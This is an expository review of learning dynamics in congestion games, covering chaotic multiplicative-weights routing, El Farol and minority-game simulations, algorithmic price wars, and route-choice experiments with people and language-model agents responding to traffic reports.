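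The result also holds for related learning rules. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, studied a family of rules, including multiplicative weights, in which agents choose the mix of options that minimises past costs plus a penalty on extreme mixes. For a wide class of penalties and any fixed ε, enough demand produces two-round cycles on equal roads and chaos on unequal ones. The researchers define a as Nε, with α + β set to 1, which is nearly the same as the earlier definition when ε is small. The limit on a can vary with the penalty. For equal roads, it is 16 with the common "log-barrier" penalty instead of 8.

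They also found a case, with an unusual penalty, in which the equilibrium is stable but chaos still exists. Small disturbances die out, but a group that starts further away may never settle, so a designer who tests only small disturbances would miss this. This can't happen with multiplicative weights itself, because an equilibrium that attracts nearby shares also attracts all others except the two extremes, 0 and 1.

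*The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) studies agents who switch strategies by comparing how well each is doing. For a two-strategy game with an uneven equilibrium, it constructs a switching rule that is chaotic above a threshold. The construction proves that such rules exist but does not show how common they are.

### Why long-run averages mislead

However much the share on road 1 fluctuates, its long-run average is exactly b. Each round subtracts a(x − b) from the log odds, and the log odds stay within fixed bounds, so the deviations must cancel out over time. The ten shares listed above already average 0.68, against an equilibrium of 0.70. The average costs of the two roads also become equal. Someone who saw only monthly averages would conclude that the drivers were in equilibrium.

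The drivers would know otherwise. Chotibut and colleagues show that their average cost is

1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b))

times the best possible. With equal roads, this is about 1.50 when a is 10 and 1.97 when a is 20, and it approaches 2 as demand grows. The price of anarchy, which covers only equilibria, stays at 1 throughout. The drivers pay more than the average cost of either road because most of them are always on whichever road is crowded. When a is 10, a single driver who gave up learning and stayed on one road would pay a third less than everyone else.

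### Predictions that change what they predict

The same map also appears in *performative prediction*, where a forecast influences the outcome it is about. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic makes drivers go elsewhere, and an investment fund that acts on a price forecast moves the price. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analyse several agents who forecast the same outcome at once. Each agent puts weights on some observed features and adjusts those weights by a form of multiplicative weights to reduce its error. The outcome shifts against the forecasts, more strongly for agents with more influence. Here L is the sum of the agents' influence.

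Piliouras and Yu prove that if the agents learn slowly enough for a given L, their forecasts converge to a point where every agent's forecast is the best available. They also prove that with two features, the forecasts become chaotic at any fixed learning rate once L is large enough. The proof requires unequal features, just as chaos on the roads requires unequal costs. L can be large because there are many agents or because a few are powerful, and the result is the same. Even one agent can cause chaos if it has enough influence.

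In the numerical example, b is 0.7 and a is 20 times the learning rate times (1 + L). At a learning rate of 0.05, the equilibrium becomes unstable when L passes about 8.5. The simulation used L = 14, which makes a equal to 15 and gives the irregular sequence listed earlier. When agents had only noisy estimates of their errors, the irregularity remained, and the agents still converged at slower learning rates. The model is very simple, with linear effects and a fixed relation between forecasts and outcomes, so real markets might be more or less stable.

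### Whether slower learning is enough

The obvious response to all these results is to make agents learn more slowly. In a congestion game, Φ decreases smoothly when agents take very small steps. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that even a population of varied learners converges to an equilibrium if all of them learn slowly enough.

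Slow learning works in congestion games because they have a potential function for it to descend, which a game of pure conflict may lack. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) modelled two rock-paper-scissors players who gradually shift towards moves that have scored well, in the limit of infinitely small steps. A tie gives one player a small bonus at the other's expense. With no bonus, the players' strategies followed regular loops. With a bonus of 0.25, three of the five starting points tabulated led to chaos, and with 0.5, four did. In the fastest case, small differences grew by a factor of about 2.7 every 16 units of time. The players never approached the equilibrium of choosing each move a third of the time, although on average they earned the same as they would have at equilibrium.

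Chaos therefore did not reduce players' average payoffs in that game, whereas on the two roads it wastes everyone's time. Sato and colleagues also suggest why chaos might last. An agent that can extrapolate can exploit an opponent whose learning follows a regular pattern, but a chaotic pattern leaves little to exploit. By that logic, the two-round cycle on equal roads should be fragile, since a driver who noticed it could always take the empty road. But if all the drivers noticed and tried this, they would again all choose the same road.

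Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions. As the number of players grew, the range of learning settings that led to a stable point shrank to nothing. Games with random payoffs do not generally have a potential function, so this result is a warning about games in general but provides little evidence about contention for a road or a server.

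The difficulty in congestion games is that the safe speed depends on demand. The 100 programs on two servers are stable if ε is below about 0.039, but with 1,000 programs the limit is about 0.004. If the programs follow the theory of regret and lower ε over time, setting it to 1/√n in round n, a group of 100 reaches the safe range after about 650 rounds and a group of 1,000 after about 63,000. At one decision per second, that takes 11 minutes for the smaller group and 17 hours for the larger. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if demand also grows in proportion to √n, the learners may never reach the safe range.

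Growth like that can't continue indefinitely, because demand in the millionth round would be 1,000 times what it was in the first. But the argument shows that growth alone can destabilize a system, even if no agent changes how it learns. People also seem to learn less cautiously than the guarantees require. Bielawski and colleagues (2021) cite experimental and econometric studies that estimated much larger learning rates.

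Slow learning looks much more practical if demand has a known ceiling. Suppose the designers expect at most 1,000 programs and choose ε so that a equals 4 at that peak. Small imbalances then disappear almost at once. When only 100 programs are running, a is 0.4 and an imbalance shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about seven rounds. Correction is slower, but the system stays stable across this tenfold range of demand. The approach fails if nobody knows the ceiling or can hold the agents to the chosen ε. Slow learning can also perform poorly. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which multiplicative weights and a variant of it did worse than simple greedy choice. The simulation study attributes this to slow stabilisation.

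### Learners with different speeds and habits

Most of these results assume that everyone learns at the same speed from the same starting point. The 2025 model of Bielawski and colleagues drops both assumptions. Each type of agent i makes up a fraction μᵢ of the population and has its own reaction strength aᵢ and its own probability xᵢ of taking road 1. Any state in which the total share on road 1 is b is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. The starting state and the learning speeds determine which one the population can reach.

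Repeating the earlier calculation for this model replaces the multiplier 1 − ab(1 − b) with

1 − (sum over types of μᵢaᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

The limit therefore applies to an average over the population. If the roads are equal and every type splits evenly between them, the average of aᵢ must stay below 8. Variety in speed does not by itself prevent instability. A population in which 90% of drivers have a = 4 and 10% have a = 50 is unstable, since the average is 8.6. Variety in habits does help, because drivers with firm habits change their behaviour less after a bad round. If half the drivers take road 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, then x(1 − x) is 0.09 for everyone instead of 0.25, and the limit rises from 8 to about 22.

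Bielawski and colleagues proved that if the roads differ and all types learn fast enough, the population is still chaotic. In one of their simulations, 999 types with reaction strengths from 6 to 42 were still moving erratically after 20,000 rounds. The whole population's share on road 1, averaged over time, still converges to b, although a single type's average may not. They compare this with the El Farol bar, where simulated attendance keeps fluctuating but has the right average. In another simulation, with two types, drivers had shorter travel times under some chaotic behavior than under some of the regular cycles.

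## Simulations of crowded bars, minority games and price wars

Proofs about learning in congestion games mostly cover agents who all follow the same simple rule. Groups whose members hold many different rules, and switch when one fails, are usually too complicated for proofs, so researchers simulate them.

### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to visit El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. An evening there is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. Nobody knows the others' plans, only the attendance in past weeks. People go if they expect fewer than 60 visitors and otherwise stay at home.

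No forecast that everyone shares can be right. If all 100 people expect fewer than 60 visitors, they all go to the bar, and if they all expect more than 60, nobody goes. A more sophisticated forecasting method fails in the same way once everyone adopts it, so people can be right only if their expectations differ.

Arthur's simulation began with several dozen forecasting rules. One rule repeats last week's attendance, another subtracts last week's attendance from 100, and a third repeats the figure from five weeks ago. If 35 people came last week, the first rule predicts 35 and the second predicts 65. Each agent received a random set of rules (6, 12 or 23, for example), tracked the accuracy of each, and followed the one that was currently the most accurate.

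Average attendance always converged to 60, whatever mix of rules Arthur tried. On average, 60% of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 visitors and 40% predicted more. Regular cycles soon vanished, because agents whose rules detected a cycle acted on it and so broke it. But weekly attendance never settled, moving above and below 60 throughout Arthur's graph of the first 100 weeks, and the agents kept changing rules. Arthur gives no figure for the size of these swings.

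The average attendance is the less informative part of the result. Arthur explains it by supposing that, for some time, 70% of the rules in use predict a crowd. Only about 30 people then come, so rules that predict about 30 become the most accurate, and agents who adopt them return to the bar. Almost any agents who avoid crowds will correct attendance in this way. In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2003) call the convergence of the average trivial and note that it requires no intelligence in the agents. As on the two roads, the average can also be correct while attendance swings widely.

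Average attendance can also differ from the bar's capacity if agents misjudge that capacity. Lus, Aydin and colleagues (2005) propose in *El Farol revisited* that attendance converges to the capacity agents perceive.

### Evolving rules and settled habits

Arthur expected that more intelligent forecasting rules would not change the results in any important way. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, tested this by letting the rules evolve. Each of their 100 agents had ten rules, each a weighted sum of the attendance in up to ten previous weeks. Before every decision, an agent made a slightly altered copy of each rule, kept the ten of these twenty rules that best fitted attendance over the last 12 weeks, and repeated this process ten times. It then acted on the best rule.

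In 300 runs of 982 weeks, attendance never settled near 60. After the first 100 weeks it averaged 56.3, and in a typical run its standard deviation was 17.6, compared with 4.9 for the coin-flip benchmark. Swings of this size require an average correlation of only about 0.12 between pairs of agents' choices, according to Mori and Johnson's variance formula.

Fogel and colleagues describe the outcome as chaos, but their statistical tests showed no chaos, cycles or trends. A random process in which each week's attendance depends only on the previous week's described the data well. They also contrast their result with a stable equilibrium in Arthur's simulation, although Arthur's attendance kept fluctuating too. The two results may differ in the size of the swings, but this is hard to judge without a figure from Arthur.

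Attendance at the bar is much steadier when agents use simple reinforcement learning. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, studied agents who make no forecasts and repeat what has worked. Each agent has, in effect, an urn of green and red balls. It draws a ball, goes to the bar if the ball is green and stays at home if it is red. It then puts the ball back and adds balls of the same colour, adding more after a better evening.

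Suppose all the agents start undecided and the bar is overcrowded in the first week. Those who went gain few green balls, while those who stayed home gain more red ones. Attendance then tends to fall, so agents who still go have good evenings and become more likely to return. Agents who rarely go tend to be disappointed when they do. Whitehead proved that the population eventually divides into agents who always go and agents who almost never do. This extends a result by John Duffy and Ed Hopkins for games in which the payoff falls gradually with crowding.

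With Arthur's numbers, the same 59 people would go every week and the other 41 would always stay at home, so attendance would stop swinging. This is an equilibrium because a regular who stayed away would miss a good evening, while a newcomer would bring attendance to 60 and make the bar too crowded to enjoy. The proof covers only the long run and does not establish how many weeks people would take to sort themselves into these two groups.

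The bar and its capacity are the same in all three models, so the assumptions about learning must cause the difference. Fogel and colleagues' agents all fit the same type of formula to the same 12 weeks of data, so a quiet spell probably moves many of their forecasts in the same direction. Arthur's agents cannot replace their rules, which preserves some disagreement among them. Whitehead's agents learn from their own evenings, so small early differences grow into opposite habits. Their learning also slows, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. The bar problem is a congestion game, and slow learning and firm habits had a similar calming effect on the two roads. Public information seems to matter less here, since Whitehead notes that the result also holds for agents who hear the attendance even when they stay at home.

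### The minority game

In 1997, Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In their *minority game*, an odd number N of agents choose side A or side B in each round, and everyone on the less crowded side wins a point. The agents learn which side won but not by how much, and they remember the last m winning sides. A *strategy* is a table that gives a choice for each of the 2^m possible histories, so there are 16 possible strategies when m is 2 and 65,536 when m is 4. Each agent draws a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game.

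Consider a round with 101 agents and a memory of two rounds, in which B and then A have just won. One of the agents has these two strategies:

| Last two winners | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | B | A |
| A, B | A | A |
| B, A | A | B |
| B, B | B | A |

The agent gives a strategy one point each time it would have picked the winning side, whether or not the agent used it. Strategy 1 has 7 points and strategy 2 has 5, so the agent follows strategy 1 and joins A. The other agents look up the same history in their own tables. If 58 agents choose A and 43 choose B, B wins and each of the 43 gains a point. Strategy 2 would have picked B, so its score rises to 6. The history is now A, B, and both of this agent's strategies pick A after that history.

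Each side gets about half the agents on average, so researchers measure the variance of the number on one side. Dividing this variance by N gives the variance per agent, which is 1/4 if everyone tosses a fair coin (or 1 in papers that record the choices as +1 and −1). In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated groups of 11 to 1,001 agents with two strategies each. They found that the variance per agent depends almost entirely on 2^m/N, the ratio of possible histories to agents.

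When the ratio is very low, the variance is far above the coin-flip level. It roughly halves each time the ratio doubles and, according to *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game*, reaches the coin-flip level at a ratio of about 0.2. It then falls to a minimum at about 0.34 and slowly climbs back towards the coin-flip level as the ratio increases. So over a range of ratios, selfish agents who can't communicate divide more evenly between the two sides than coin-flippers do.

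Sources differ on where the minimum lies. *Econophysics* (2009) gives 0.3374, while Savit and colleagues, and Moro in *The Minority Game*, put it near 0.5. The minimum is hard to locate precisely, partly because memory, m, is a whole number of rounds. With 101 agents, for example, the ratio jumps from 0.32 to 0.63 when m goes from 5 to 6.

Physicists treat the minimum as a *phase transition*, where a system's behaviour changes in kind. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, distinguish the two phases by whether the history helps to predict the next winner. Below the transition, each side wins equally often after every history the agents can remember, and no agent in Savit and colleagues' simulations won significantly more than half the time. Above it, one side wins more often after some histories, and some agents win more than half the time. Results below the transition also depend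 on the strategies' starting scores, as *Physics and Complexity* (2012) notes, so one simulated group can fluctuate less than another with the same N and m.

Below the transition, the winners can still be predictable from a longer history than the agents remember. With 101 agents and a memory of four rounds, the last four winners didn't help predict the next one, but the last five did, because the agents had removed only the patterns that they could see. Challet and Zhang found that when agents with different memories played together, those with longer memories won more, up to a memory of about six rounds.

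### Crowds and anticrowds

Savit and colleagues explain the herding at low ratios by following one history through the game. When it first appears, no strategy has an advantage and the agents divide almost evenly. If A wins, every strategy that gives A for this history gains a point. The next time the history appears, an agent will choose A if either of its two strategies gives A, which is the case for about three quarters of agents. With 101 agents, about 76 choose A and B wins easily. Strategies that give B then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the agents divide almost evenly at the third appearance. Each history therefore alternates between an almost even split and a large majority for the side that won when it last appeared.

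In this phase the standard deviation grows in proportion to N, but above the transition it grows only with the square root of N, as it does for agents who choose by flipping a coin.

Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game*, give a more general account. It builds on an earlier finding by Challet and Zhang that the size of the swings hardly changes if agents draw only from 2^(m+1) strategies, which form 2^m pairs of exact opposites. Agents who use the same strategy always act together and form a *crowd*. Agents who use the opposite strategy always do the reverse and form an *anticrowd*, which cancels out an equal number of the crowd. The remaining agents move as a block. A block of d agents that is equally likely to go either way has a variance of d²/4, so

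Variance = sum over opposite pairs of ¼ × (crowd − anticrowd)²

When 35 agents are divided between a strategy and its opposite, the pair adds 156 to the variance if the agents split 30 to 5, but only 0.25 if they split 18 to 17.

With a memory of two rounds, the reduced set has only eight strategies. About 23% of agents hold the top-scoring strategy and use it. Its opposite scores lowest, so only the 1.6% or so of agents who drew it twice use it. Large crowds therefore face almost no anticrowds. At memory lengths near the variance minimum, the opposite of the most popular strategy also tends to be popular, so most of the two groups' choices cancel. With a very long memory, there are so many strategies that hardly any two agents use the same one or its opposite. Each agent then counts as a separate group and adds ¼ to the variance, for a total of N/4, the same as if all N agents chose by coin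 flip.

The table gives Hart and colleagues' approximate formulas for 101 agents with two strategies each. For short memories, the formulas give a higher and a lower estimate, depending on how closely a strategy's popularity follows its score. Simulated values scatter around this range. If the agents chose by coin flip, the standard deviation would be 5.0.

| Memory m | Ratio 2^m/N | Standard deviation (agents) |
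|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 10.2 to 14.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 7.3 to 10.3 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 5.2 to 7.3 |
| 7 | 1.27 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 4.9 |

Agents need very little coordination to beat the benchmark. A standard deviation of 3.9 corresponds to an average correlation of only −0.004 between two agents' choices.

Challet and Zhang gave 1,001 agents between two and nine strategies each and found that agents generally did worse with more of them. They attributed this to agents switching too readily to whichever strategy had just pulled ahead. Crowding is probably another reason, since an agent with more strategies is more likely to hold one of the most successful. When agents remember two rounds, the share that hold the top strategy rises from 23% with two strategies each to 41% with four.

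Copying successful players can be even worse. In another of their simulations, Challet and Zhang regularly replaced the worst player with a clone of the best. The swings shrank over time when a clone sometimes received one new strategy, but when the clones were exact, the population lost its variety and the swings became very large.

### Whether the history has to be true

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna found that a false history works about as well as the real one. In each round, Cavagna showed all the agents the same random list in place of the real list of recent winners, but they still awarded points to the strategies that matched the real winner. With up to 101 agents, the curve looked the same, including the range in which agents beat coin flips. When each agent received a different random list, they did no better or worse than coin-flippers. The agents therefore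 need a common signal to coordinate or to herd, but the signal can be random.

In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili later confirmed this claim below the transition but found that real histories give a lower variance above it. Above the transition, some histories make one side more likely to win, so some come up more often than others. This reduces the effective number of histories, which has the same effect as lowering the ratio.

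In *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game*, Ho, Man and colleagues then simulated up to 3,232 agents and found a difference below the transition as well. When the ratio is under about 0.2, real histories give a higher variance than random ones. In a real game, each history tends to appear twice in every 2^(m+1) rounds, with A winning once and B winning once. All the strategies' scores then return to about the same level, and the cycle of stampedes starts again. Random histories don't reset the scores regularly, so the scores drift further apart and agents stay longer with one strategy. Hung and Liaw's *Effective memory of the minority game* also reports a substantial difference in this phase. Ho and colleagues think earlier studies missed the difference because variation between runs hid it in groups of about 100 agents.

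Cavagna's main observation holds despite these corrections, because agents who share a random signal still herd at low ratios. A public report can therefore synchronise agents even if it contains no information about which option is crowded.

### Price wars between programs

Agents in the bar problem and the minority game choose among fixed options, whereas programs that set prices change the options as they compete. Kephart, who had worked on the computational ecology model, studied such programs at IBM. *Dynamic Pricing by Software Agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes simulated markets in which sellers offer the same product. Some buyers pick a seller at random, and others use a program to find the lowest price. When each seller sets whatever price earns it the most at that moment, price wars can recur endlessly.

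In a simple example, two sellers with no costs take turns setting a price, and buyers will pay up to $1. Half of the buyers choose a seller at random and the rest choose the cheaper one, so the cheaper seller gets 75% of the sales and the other gets 25%. If the rival charges 80 cents, a seller earns almost 60 cents per buyer in the market by charging slightly less, but only 25 cents by charging $1. The sellers therefore keep undercutting each other until the price falls below 33 cents. Undercutting then earns less than 25 cents per buyer, so one seller goes back to $1 and serves only buyers who don't compare prices. The other raises its price to just under $1, and the undercutting starts again.

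No pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium, because at least one seller can always gain by changing its price. Prices therefore do not settle even when the sellers take turns, although taking turns guarantees that congestion games settle.

Foresight can shorten the price war. Suppose one seller adds up its income for this turn and the next, and correctly expects its short-sighted rival to undercut it. If it undercuts a price p, it earns about 0.75p now and 0.25p after the rival's reply, or p in total. If it charges $1 instead, it earns 25 cents each turn, or 50 cents in total. It therefore stops undercutting and returns to $1 when the price falls to 50 cents, instead of 33. The average price rises from about 67 to 75 cents, so both sellers gain at the buyers' expense.

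Kephart and colleagues gave sellers longer foresight through Q-learning, a method that learns from repeated trials how much each action is worth in the long run. These sellers made higher profits, and the price wars became smaller or stopped. This outcome was not certain in advance, because the standard guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy does not apply when rivals are learning too. Foresight worked better here than trend-following did in the delay model because the sellers took account of how a rival would respond to their prices.

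### What simulations can show

Fogel and colleagues point out that the outcome of any such simulation depends strictly on the rules the investigator writes into it. In the bar problem, for example, attendance can show large random swings or the bar can end up with a fixed set of regulars, depending on the learning rule. A designer who knows only the number of users and the capacity therefore cannot tell from these models whether a real system will be stable.

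A single counterexample from a simulation can still disprove a general claim. Arthur now seems to have been too confident in expecting that smarter forecasting would make no important difference. But Fogel and colleagues changed the type of rule, let the rules evolve and added randomness to the learning all at once, so their experiment does not show which change mattered most. Cavagna's experiment provides better evidence about causes because it changed only the history that agents saw, but one of its conclusions did not hold in much larger groups.

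A conclusion is more reliable if it holds under different rules. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* reports that the results change substantially when agents can replace their strategies during the game. Its sequel, *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, reports that many general features persist. For example, results for groups of different sizes still fall on a common curve, though its shape is different.

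The models also make different predictions about individuals, which researchers can test on people and on language models. Whitehead's learners should switch less and less until each one has a fixed habit. In a herding minority game, about three quarters of agents should choose the side that won the last time the same history appeared, but only on every second appearance of that history. Average attendance would not distinguish between the two models, so an experiment has to record each agent's choice in every round.

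## Experiments on route choice with people and with AI agents

People who repeatedly choose between two congested roads mostly neither swing together from side to side, like agents in a herding minority game, nor settle into fixed habits, like Whitehead's learners. In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), groups of 18 people, mostly law and economics students, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With n drivers, a trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, and faster trips earned more money. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, so every trip takes 30 units. A driver who switched alone to the side road would take 33 units, and one who switched alone to the main road would take 32.

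In six groups, drivers learned only their own travel time, and an average of 5.98 took the side road. In six other groups, drivers also learned the travel time on the road they had not taken, and the average was 6.06. In every group, the number on the side road kept fluctuating until the last round, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9 drivers. That is slightly less than the 2.0 expected if each driver had taken the side road at random with probability 1/3. The fluctuations lengthened the average trip by only about 3%.

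About a quarter of the drivers changed roads in each round, and those who changed more often tended to earn less. Information about the other road reduced the fluctuations only slightly. Selten and colleagues suggest that drivers without this information sometimes changed roads only to check conditions on the other one.

The drivers also reacted differently to fast and slow trips. About 44% were "direct" responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip. Another 14% were "contrary" responders, who tended to change roads after a fast trip, as a driver would if they expected the fast road to attract a crowd. The rest showed no strong tendency. Opposite reactions partly cancel, like the crowds and anticrowds of the minority game. These differences need not exist from the start. In a simulation by Selten and colleagues, 18 identical learners developed different habits and matched the experiment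 on six measures, although only one of 12,100 combinations of starting values gave such a match.

### When people sort themselves into roles

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, tested the prediction that learners eventually divide into those who always enter a market and those who never do. Nine groups of six people played for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a single entrant, $8.20 each to two, $6.20 each to three, and so on, so exactly two people enter in equilibrium.

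Players in three groups learned only their own payoffs and didn't know that they were playing against anyone. Players in three other groups knew the rules and were told how many people had entered. The extra information did not help these groups. They fluctuated about as much as the first three, and their average payoff was $7.60 a round, compared with $7.82 for the first three. Players in the last three groups also saw what each person had chosen. One of these groups reached the equilibrium in round 54 and another in round 85, and both stayed there until the end. The third held it for only seven rounds.

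The learning models that Duffy and Hopkins studied don't predict a benefit from seeing individual choices. The benefit probably arose because people could see who had become a regular entrant and stopped competing with them. But three groups per condition is a small sample, and experiments with the minority game found no such benefit. Bottazzi (2003), in *A Laboratory Experiment on the Minority Game*, reports that groups of five coordinated remarkably well over 100 rounds, but that full information about the others' choices did not significantly improve efficiency. Devetag (2007), in *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games*, also found no gain from information on individual choices, although seeing more than one past round seemed to help.

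The payoffs may explain the difference. In the market game, regular entrants earn $8.20 and everyone else earns $8.00, so players have little reason to object to a fixed role. In a five-person minority game, at least three people lose every round, and none of them has a reason to accept losing permanently.

People can also keep behaving differently from one another without reaching such a division. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports substantial individual differences that did not diminish with practice.

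### Fifty AI drivers and four traffic reports

The AI drivers of Ezaki and colleagues chose between two identical roads. A road with n of the N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a share p of the drivers takes one road, the average trip is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

This is 60 minutes for an even split and 100 when everyone takes the same road.

Each driver was a separate call to the language model GPT-5.4 mini, with its reasoning mode off. The prompt gave the rules, the roads the driver had taken and the travel times over the last five days, and that day's traffic report. Ezaki and colleagues tested four types of report, each in ten groups of 50 drivers for 60 rounds. The table gives medians across the ten groups, except in the last column, which gives means.

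| Report | Average trip (minutes) | Imbalance | Switching share | Share choosing yesterday's less crowded road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Tip plus warning | 95 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Let f be the share of drivers in a given round who choose yesterday's less crowded road. Then

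average trip = 60 + 160[(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f]

So a group loses time if it consistently leans towards that road or away from it, and also if its response varies from day to day.

Drivers without a report knew only about their own trips, but this was enough to synchronise them. In the group that swung from 29:21 to 2:48, all the drivers on the slower road left it, while most of the others stayed. The consistent lean accounted for almost all the time these groups lost. When drivers saw yesterday's travel times, the lean was weaker and accounted for about 6 minutes of lost time, and day-to-day variation accounted for another 5.

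The lean almost vanished with the bare tip. Most drivers still changed roads each day, but the moves in the two directions nearly cancelled. The bare tip was the best of the four reports, but its 64 minutes is longer than the 60.8 that coin flips would give. By Mori and Johnson's variance formula, an average correlation of about 0.09 between two drivers' choices is enough to explain the gap.

Nearly all the drivers avoided the recommended road because of the warning that many others might switch to it. The road stayed almost empty, so the next day's report recommended it again, with the same warning.

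This state is not an equilibrium, since at a 47:3 split a driver who switched alone would cut the trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4. Yet none of the ten groups left this state when Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to round 100. In similar groups of 20, a driver occasionally tried the empty road and had a fast trip, but almost always went back the next day.

In one of the warned groups, 89% of the reasons that drivers gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This suggests that each driver was trying to anticipate and avoid a rush that didn't happen, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

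### Changing the message or its audience

How a group behaved depended heavily on the message it was currently receiving. In some groups, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times in round 31. At least 96% of the drivers chose the empty road in that round, so the crowding moved to that road and trips took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings shrank over the next few rounds, and the average trip in rounds 36 to 50 took 67 to 74 minutes. When the warning replaced travel times instead, no driver chose the recommended road on the first day.

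Trips were shortest when only some of the drivers were warned. In groups of 20, where the other drivers saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. Mixing the two messages can split drivers more evenly between the roads, because about 70% of those who see travel times choose yesterday's less crowded road, compared with about 4% of those who get the warning. If 30% of drivers get the warning, the expected share choosing that road is 0.7 × 0.695 + 0.3 × 0.038, or almost exactly half.

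This calculation predicts the average response but not the fluctuations around it. In groups of 50, trips were shortest when 12 drivers were warned. The imbalance was then 0.13, compared with 0.04 in the calculation. Drivers who got the same message probably still moved together to some extent.

Adding yesterday's travel times to the tip lengthened the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes and made every group oscillate, but adding them to the warning shortened the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes.

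Publishing yesterday's travel times cut the AI drivers' average trip from 96 minutes to 71, but it lengthened the average trip of simple learning programs from 61 minutes to 91. These programs kept an estimate of the time on each road and were more likely to choose the one that looked faster. Without the report, they did about as well as if they had flipped coins. With it, they swung back and forth between roads, probably because the published times pulled all their estimates towards the same values, whereas without a report each program learned from its own trips. Whether publishing travel times stabilizes a group's choices therefore depends on how its members decide, not only on how accurate the times are.

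### Other models and reasoning settings

Ezaki and colleagues also tested the tip with and without the warning on groups running on two other companies' models. The warning raised the median trip from 86 to 89 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 79 to 83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only about a quarter of these drivers followed the tip when it came without the warning, so the warning had fewer choices to change. None of the groups met the researchers' full definition of a frozen state, which also requires that few drivers switch.

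Reasoning before answering broke up the crowd in GPT-5.4 mini but created one in GPT-6 Luna. Warned groups on GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 minutes with low reasoning effort and 75 with medium effort, and none of them froze. All ten groups on the newer GPT-6 Luna froze at its default reasoning setting, including the five that received only the bare tip, but none froze without reasoning.

### People on the same roads

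Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes with yesterday's travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning. Choosing routes by coin flip would average 62.0 minutes in a group of this size. AI groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

People differed from one another much more than the AI drivers did. Some usually followed the report and others usually went against it, similar to the mix of direct and contrary responders in the experiment by Selten and colleagues. People's tendencies were also more stable. The correlation between the first and second halves of the game was 0.73 with travel times and 0.81 with the warning, compared with 0.14 and 0.23 for the AI drivers. On average, people chose yesterday's less crowded road 51% of the time under either message.

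The comparison is not entirely fair to the AI drivers. Their prompt asked them to consider how others might react, while the instructions for people did not. People could also earn a bonus for short trips. Still, 47 of the 119 people who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning said they usually took the other road because they expected others to switch. Many people therefore reason in the way that trapped the AI drivers, but they don't all do so at the same time.

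In 24 more groups, another 240 people shared the roads with AI drivers running on GPT-5.4 mini. Everyone received the tip and warning. People knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. The first and last rows of the table come from the earlier all-human and all-AI groups.

| AI drivers out of 20 | People's average trip (minutes) | AI drivers' average trip (minutes) | Group average (minutes) | People choosing yesterday's less crowded road |
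|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 | 51% |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 | 83% |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 | 91% |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 | – |

People gradually moved to the road that the AI drivers avoided. With 15 AI drivers and 5 people, the share of people on that road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. If all the AI drivers take one road and all the people take the other, the AI drivers' trips take 80 minutes and the people's trips take 40. An AI driver who switched roads would need only 44 minutes, but the AI drivers hardly ever switched.

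People could balance the roads almost completely when there were 5 or 10 AI drivers, but not when there were 15, because at least 15 drivers were then usually on the same road. Imbalance in the groups with 15 was 0.26, close to the minimum of about 0.24 that the AI drivers' choices allowed. The AI drivers' trips were still almost twice as long as the people's, although group averages alone would suggest that people had spared the AI drivers most of the effects of their mistake.

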